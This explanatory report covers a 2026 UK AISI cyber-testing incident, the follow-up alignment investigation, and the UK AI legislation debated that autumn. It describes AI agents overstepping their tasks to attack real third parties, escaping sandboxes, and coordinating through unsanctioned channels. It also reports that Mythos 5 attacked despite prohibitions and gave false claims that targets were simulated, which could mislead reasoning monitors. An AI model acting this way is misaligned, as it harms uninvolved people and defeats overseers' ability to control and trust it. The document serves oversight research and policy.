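AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was standard in its cyber testing at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. In the similar incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet. In another case, an OpenAI agent spent days hacking a company and OpenAI reportedly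 took a week to notice, according to iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026).

### The pause and the new controls

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. Staff would have to justify giving an agent any internet access and could limit which connections it made. AISI would monitor tests live and be able to block actions as they happened. It would also redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and check that each task could be solved within the rules.

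That last check dealt with one of AISI's own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's limits. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct ones. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

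Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

"Most" implies that some tests were still on hold, and AISI described the work so far as a first phase. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. By 26 October, AISI had not published a blog post devoted to the results. The audit could matter a good deal because Anthropic missed one of its own four incidents when it first searched its records, and found it only while preparing transcripts for an outside review. METR, a research non-profit, had agreed to review AISI's incident independently, but in late October AISI was still arranging METR's access to the transcripts.

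Other governments were working on the same problem. Australian guidance published on 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations that test AI agents for hacking ability not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends that they rehearse an emergency shutdown.

### Why the model acted as it did

AISI published its explanation on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found support for what they call "motivated reasoning": Mythos 5 often concluded on inadequate grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated, and often did not consider the possible harm at all. It also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would hurt a real person. Other models had the same problems, mostly to a lesser degree.

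("Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology. Here it describes a pattern in the model's written reasoning, and one can accept the finding without believing that the model has motives like a person's.)

The researchers tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They summarised the record of the run, stopping just before the attack, as agents do during long tasks to keep track of earlier work. They then added statements to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Finally, they either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

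After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but even after sixteen it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding an attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Their concern about those three cases was reasonable. But the other 22 suggest that a plain prohibition in July might have prevented much of the trouble, and that more facts about the maintainer would have helped little.

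The investigators also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, the model noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions.

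A more mundane explanation for the one-sidedness is that a model could have picked up the habit of assuming its targets are simulated, since in hacking exercises they nearly always are. But a habit does not easily explain why Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and then attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

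The comparison with other models is less clear. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked despite saying that it would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between words and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but that may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its behaviour. Newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

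The people in all these follow-up experiments really were simulated, so a model that said so was right. GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that the researchers left it out of the replay experiments. A developer could argue that an attack on someone the model correctly believes to be fictional shows nothing about how it would treat a real person. AISI answers that Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated in July, although they were real. It therefore recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

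False justifications may also make models harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by a confident statement that everyone involved is fictional. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident at the company.

Anthropic published a parallel analysis on the same day. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and describes "severe overreach and dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic had shared their findings during the work, and neither is disinterested, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. METR's review should therefore be worth more than a third opinion usually is.

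### A misuse test and a failure of control

AISI uses its cyber ranges to measure what a hostile person could do by misusing a model, so it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and opened the internet connection. But the agents in the incident were working for a government body on a legitimate task, and some of them went beyond it with no hostile person involved.

In 2025 the Center for AI Policy had objected that the renamed institute would cover only harms with "a clear perpetrator". The August 2026 incident had no such perpetrator, unless AISI itself counts as one. The institute concluded that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models. It said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

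Whether this was a loss of control depends on how much weight one gives to the operators' ability to stop the system. AISI stopped the agents easily once it knew what they were doing, but for up to three days it had not noticed their behaviour and so could not correct it. "A lapse of control" might be a fairer description. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such cases "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way that nobody wanted. The term fits the evidence well, because the agents were pursuing the goal AISI had given them and not one of their own.

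The remedies also draw on both safety and security work. Network controls and live monitoring are ordinary security measures that limit the damage from an agent, whether a criminal is directing it or it has exceeded its instructions. But they do not explain why an agent exceeded its instructions or make the next model less likely to do so. AISI's security team discovered the incident, and its alignment researchers then had to work out why it happened. An institute that studied only misuse could have repaired its network but would have had to rely on Anthropic for the explanation.

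AISI (2026) argued that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. It also said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The ten runs took place under unusual conditions, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would behave similarly.

### Should a government tester have allowed it?

The developer and blogger Simon Willison began his post on the case with "It happened again" (Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*). He noted that this time the British government's institute had accidentally attacked others while the safety filters were off. That is worse than a company doing it, because AISI exists to find dangers before they reach the public, and its test exposed strangers to one without their consent.

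AISI had also had some warning. In April it had reported that a sandboxed agent had worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had published its findings on cheating. Both results were reasons to expect models to look beyond the task, though neither predicted an attack on a third party. AISI conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

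AISI argued that a realistic test should include internet access because human attackers have it, and that a test without it may underestimate what a model makes possible. This argument supports some internet access, but less than AISI allowed. The agents were meant to use the connection to download tools, which does not require unrestricted access, and AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The need for realism also does not explain why nobody was watching. AISI's later tests on Zero Energy gave alarming results without any internet access.

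Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* put more of the responsibility on the test set-up. The analyst firm said models do not necessarily "go rogue on their own", but testers can easily create the conditions for an attack. It named limits on internet access as the first line of defence, and AISI agreed with this advice. The October experiments count against putting all the responsibility on the set-up, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading that it must not.

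The better defence is that AISI published its own failure a week after discovering it. Its report included the number of runs, the faulty instructions and the lack of monitoring, and it had already told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. Publishing the failure does not excuse the original decision, but it was useful to other testers. Open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in the field, so some testers were probably running the same risk.

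## Government policy and proposed law in autumn 2026

No AI law required AISI to disclose its July incident, or OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose theirs. Companies also volunteer their unreleased models for AISI to test. In autumn 2026 ministers began to consider binding rules, starting with a bill written mainly for the operators of essential services. By the end of November the prime minister was asking other countries to agree that humans must stay in control of AI.

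### What Burnham's government inherited

Labour had said since 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful AI models, and in February 2025 Kyle was still promising to make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and had not introduced one by late September, as Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. That left general law on data protection, equality and consumer rights, plus the companies' promises.

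The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called this arrangement "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Many regulators deal with some harm from AI, but no single body coordinates them. Developers can also pass liability on to their customers, so an employer that buys a tool for flagging workers for disciplinary action may have to answer for faults that only the developer could have found. The committee wanted a dedicated AI law and, according to Heaton, a single independent regulator to enforce it.

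The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and it credited the government with reducing some risks to national security. It was in effect asking for a law on the harms that Kyle had excluded from AISI's focus.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI, on 4 September. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she described how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to get past the limits of a test and had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

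### The department AISI answers to

Burnham's government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI since 2023. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over much of cyber policy. Official websites were slow to reflect the change, and the government's site lists DSIT as the publisher of the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), although the title names DCMS.

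AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The Cabinet Office issued both of Narayan's autumn statements on AISI's work and published the October announcements jointly with AISI, the NCSC and DCMS. At the end of November, the AISI web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described AISI as a research organisation within DSIT, in standard footer text that nobody seems to have updated.

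Onwurah addressed Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so AISI could in principle have reported to Narayan through either. But Narayan's own letters and statements mention only the Cabinet Office.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, also reports directly to Burnham.

### The statement of 7 September

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, gave the government's first full account of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Agents had got around technical controls and reached real systems. One had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through unintended channels.

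Narayan wrote that all the incidents happened during testing or development, that some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation. Existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, according to Narayan, but the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. These claims are consistent if the first is about the testers and the second is about the organisations their agents attacked, which would mean that a company can follow every rule that applies to it and still be harmed by someone else's badly run test.

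The statement's most important sentence for policy was Narayan's warning that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques to secure and control them, the result could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security". Describing loss of control as a national security risk placed it clearly within "AI security", so the government could act on it without changing AISI's name or remit.

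The measures were mostly funding and guidance. The Defence Investment Plan provided £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. The NCSC had published advice in August on using such agents securely. It was also leading development of Cyber Shield, a national project with industry to use AI in defence. Narayan promised to consider whether the government's cyber security standards and codes needed stronger rules for autonomous AI, but the statement placed no new duty on the companies that build the models.

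Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan nine days later about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. The minister also confirmed that there had been no letter to cabinet colleagues on AI regulation the previous week, only an article in The Times. At that point the government had neither ruled out a law nor committed to one.

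### The measures of 12 October

Five weeks after the first statement, Narayan (2026) announced new measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 government departments. The government would now urgently extend this work, starting with the systems at highest risk.

The figure comes to about two and a half flaws per repository, which is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release issued the same day, more cautiously calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. Still, an attacker with a similar model could also have found any flaw that a government team finds with AI.

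The government also started planning for what it calls agentic AI incidents, in which AI agents cause serious harm. Such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Officials would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the incident and help those affected. Containing it may be the hardest part. If an agent runs on rented computers abroad, for example, the British authorities may need someone there to switch it off.

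Narayan then said the government would consider whether the rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, could help people understand and protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". This was a change from the February 2025 press release, which had left out loss of control.

One idea was to require or encourage the reporting of near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines have long used such reports to find dangers before an accident. The failed attack on an open-source project in AISI's July test would be a good example of a near miss, and a rule that covers only successful attacks would exclude it.

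Narayan also promised to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built, tested and runs a model. Details were to follow in the coming months.

The voluntary system was fragile because AISI had no legal right of access to models, so ministers had to negotiate to keep it. Narayan also said that they had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks included a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. They succeeded, and AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

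In the press release, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit the government to anything specific. Narayan also asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill extends existing cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy, transport and drinking water. It also brings in data centres and managed service providers, which are companies that run other organisations' IT. An attacker who breaks into one of these providers may be able to reach all of its customers.

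According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), an organisation covered by the bill would have to report the basic facts of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have 72 hours from the same point to send a fuller report on the incident's nature and likely effects. Both reports would go to the regulator and the NCSC. After the fuller report, a company that runs computers for hospitals, for example, would also have to tell the customers who had probably been harmed, and keep them informed.

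The duty would cover a serious breach of a system's security even if the service kept running. That is useful against intruders who at first seek only access to a system, as some did in autumn 2026. Organisations that failed to comply would face larger fines than under the existing rules.

However, the bill does not cover most of the public sector. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Lords committee on national resilience criticised the bill's limited scope on 16 November. A senior official in the Government Cyber Unit had told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came ten days after the committee's criticism.

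The government responded on 30 November by promising to amend the bill. The amendment would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services, so departments would remain outside them for now. Fining a department mostly moves public money from one account to another, but reporting deadlines and inspections would work just as well for a ministry as for a water company.

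The bill does not obviously cover AI developers either, because a company testing its own model in a laboratory is not running a hospital's IT or supplying drinking water. Near-miss reporting under the bill would then apply to an electricity company whose AI agent misbehaved, but perhaps not to the agent's developer.

A government amendment tabled on 19 October may change this. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (rules made under powers that an Act gives them) after consulting the industry. Smith (2026) took a much more alarming view in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, reading the clause as giving the government very broad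 discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

The clause's effect depends on secondary legislation that does not exist yet. Smith's worry about discretion is fair, because Parliament would be granting the power before it knows how ministers will use it. A British regulator could probably do little if an American or Chinese company refused an inspection, unless the company had staff, property or customers in the UK that it wanted to keep.

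The bill was close to becoming law by early December, after more than five years of development. The government introduced it in the Commons in 2025. In October 2026 the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can become law.

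### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed parliamentary criticism of the voluntary system. The committee shared the premise of Kyle's Munich speech that people will use AI only if they trust it. But it concluded that research was not enough, because recent incidents had damaged trust and the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

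It identified ten gaps. The table lists them with the closest measure or idea in the government's September and October announcements and the amendment of 19 October.

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest government measure or idea |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | None |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Voluntary access for AISI; possibly the October amendment, on Smith's reading |
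| No independent verification of safety claims | Exploratory work on verification |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | NCSC guidance on AI agents |
| No proof of safety required before release | Narayan's request not to release uncontrolled systems |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Near-miss reporting under consideration |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | None |
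| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Narayan's request that companies listen to their scientists |

Most of the entries on the right are advice, requests or ideas under consideration. The committee finished its report three weeks after ministers tabled the October amendment and still listed model access and incident reporting as gaps, so it evidently did not think the amendment had closed them.

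"Irreversible release" refers mainly to open-weight models. The committee noted that Chinese developers were publishing more and more of these models, and that they were cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. A power to halt deployment would do little once people had downloaded such a model, so any safeguard would have to work before release. Most of the developers concerned are outside the UK's jurisdiction.

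*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September a group of peers asked for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to halt a dangerous AI system. The objection in the headline is that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. If the government switched off an American model that thousands of companies used, it might prevent one harm but cause another by depriving those companies of a tool they needed.

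The committee proposed five approaches that would work together, because it did not think any single law would be enough: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would probably change the most. The other domestic measures mostly require someone to identify a risk or a culprit first, while a general duty would require developers to look for dangers that no rule yet covers. Such a broad duty is also harder to comply with, because a company cannot easily know when it has done enough.

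The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal answer is due in January 2027.

### The case for keeping AISI a research body

Proposals for statutory powers raise the question of who should hold them. AISI has the expertise, but the committee credited AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted to protect both. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

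The main argument for leaving AISI as it is is that companies will tell it more than they would tell a regulator. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model behaves strangely in long tasks and does not understand why. It has good reason to ask AISI for help if AISI can only do research. If AISI could also fine the company or delay the model, the company's lawyers would want to control every conversation. AISI might then receive only what the law required, which could include access to the model but not an engineer's candid account of what went wrong.

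The most advanced models come mostly from the United States and China, and a small regulator in London has limited means of forcing foreign companies to hand over unreleased models. A researcher whose findings are useful to those companies may have a better chance of getting access. AISI also has to compete with them for staff, many of whom would probably rather study new models than enforce rules.

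The investigation of AISI's own incident partly supports this argument. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings, which a regulator and a company facing a penalty might not have done. But AISI still lacked the details it needed about Mythos 5's training.

The committee objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not resolve disagreements between AISI and a company about whether a model is safe enough to release.

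AISI needs the trust of the public as well as the companies. Because it depends on the companies' goodwill, it may also be suspected of being too close to the industry. In her September letter, Onwurah raised a similar concern about the chair of another public agency, ARIA, which funds research, some of it on AI. She said Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining ARIA's chair.

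The natural compromise is a separate regulator with legal powers that takes technical advice from AISI. Britain already does something like this in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to learn from them and another enforces the rules. Companies would still be wary of telling AISI anything it might pass on to the regulator, so the law would have to settle which of AISI's findings the regulator could use. The regulator would also need some experts of its own to understand those findings. Even so, this seems better than either alternative. If AISI became the regulator, it could lose much of the candour that makes its research valuable, and without any regulator, nobody could act on a finding that a company ignored.

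### The letter of 29 November and the prime minister's response

On Saturday 28 November, two days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research and the pace of progress. The next day AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter on the growing risks (AI Security Institute, 2026). The letter became public on Monday 30 November at Burnham's request.

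In the letter, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported. The prime minister received the warning and chose to publish it. AISI's alignment researchers had started from much the same view in the research agenda they published in May 2025.

Burnham addressed the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, on the same afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records the central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. He said that development might soon involve few people or none, and that nobody could guarantee control over the result. He called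 this a "dangerous tipping point".

Burnham was describing a possible future, based on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. The companies know most about how far AI has taken over their own research, but they have commercial reasons to describe their technology as powerful. AISI's independent testing is therefore especially useful, provided the companies let the institute examine the systems they use internally. The committee had listed the lack of controls on those systems among the gaps it identified.

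The UK will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
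- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is about control, the next two would help governments find out whether developers have that control, and only the last mentions misuse. The word "safety" also returned, 21 months after ministers removed it from AISI's name.

The second and third guardrails correspond to two of the gaps the committee identified, incident reporting and independent verification. But Burnham proposed them as an international agreement and did not announce a British law to put them into effect in the meantime. None of the four guardrails would explicitly give a government the power to stop a model.

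Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that the prime minister would chair. The recent Budget had set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A National Cyber Action Plan, already delayed, was due on 9 December.

The international plan will be much harder to carry out. Britain had complained that the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity, and the first guardrail is open to the same complaint. It does not define who "we" are when an AI system "does what we want", or what test a developer would have to pass. AISI is supposed to make the proposals more precise by publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments would also need a way to check each other's compliance, because China and the United States are unlikely to slow their companies down based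 only on promises. The compact may therefore depend heavily on the verification technology that Narayan had only begun to explore in October.
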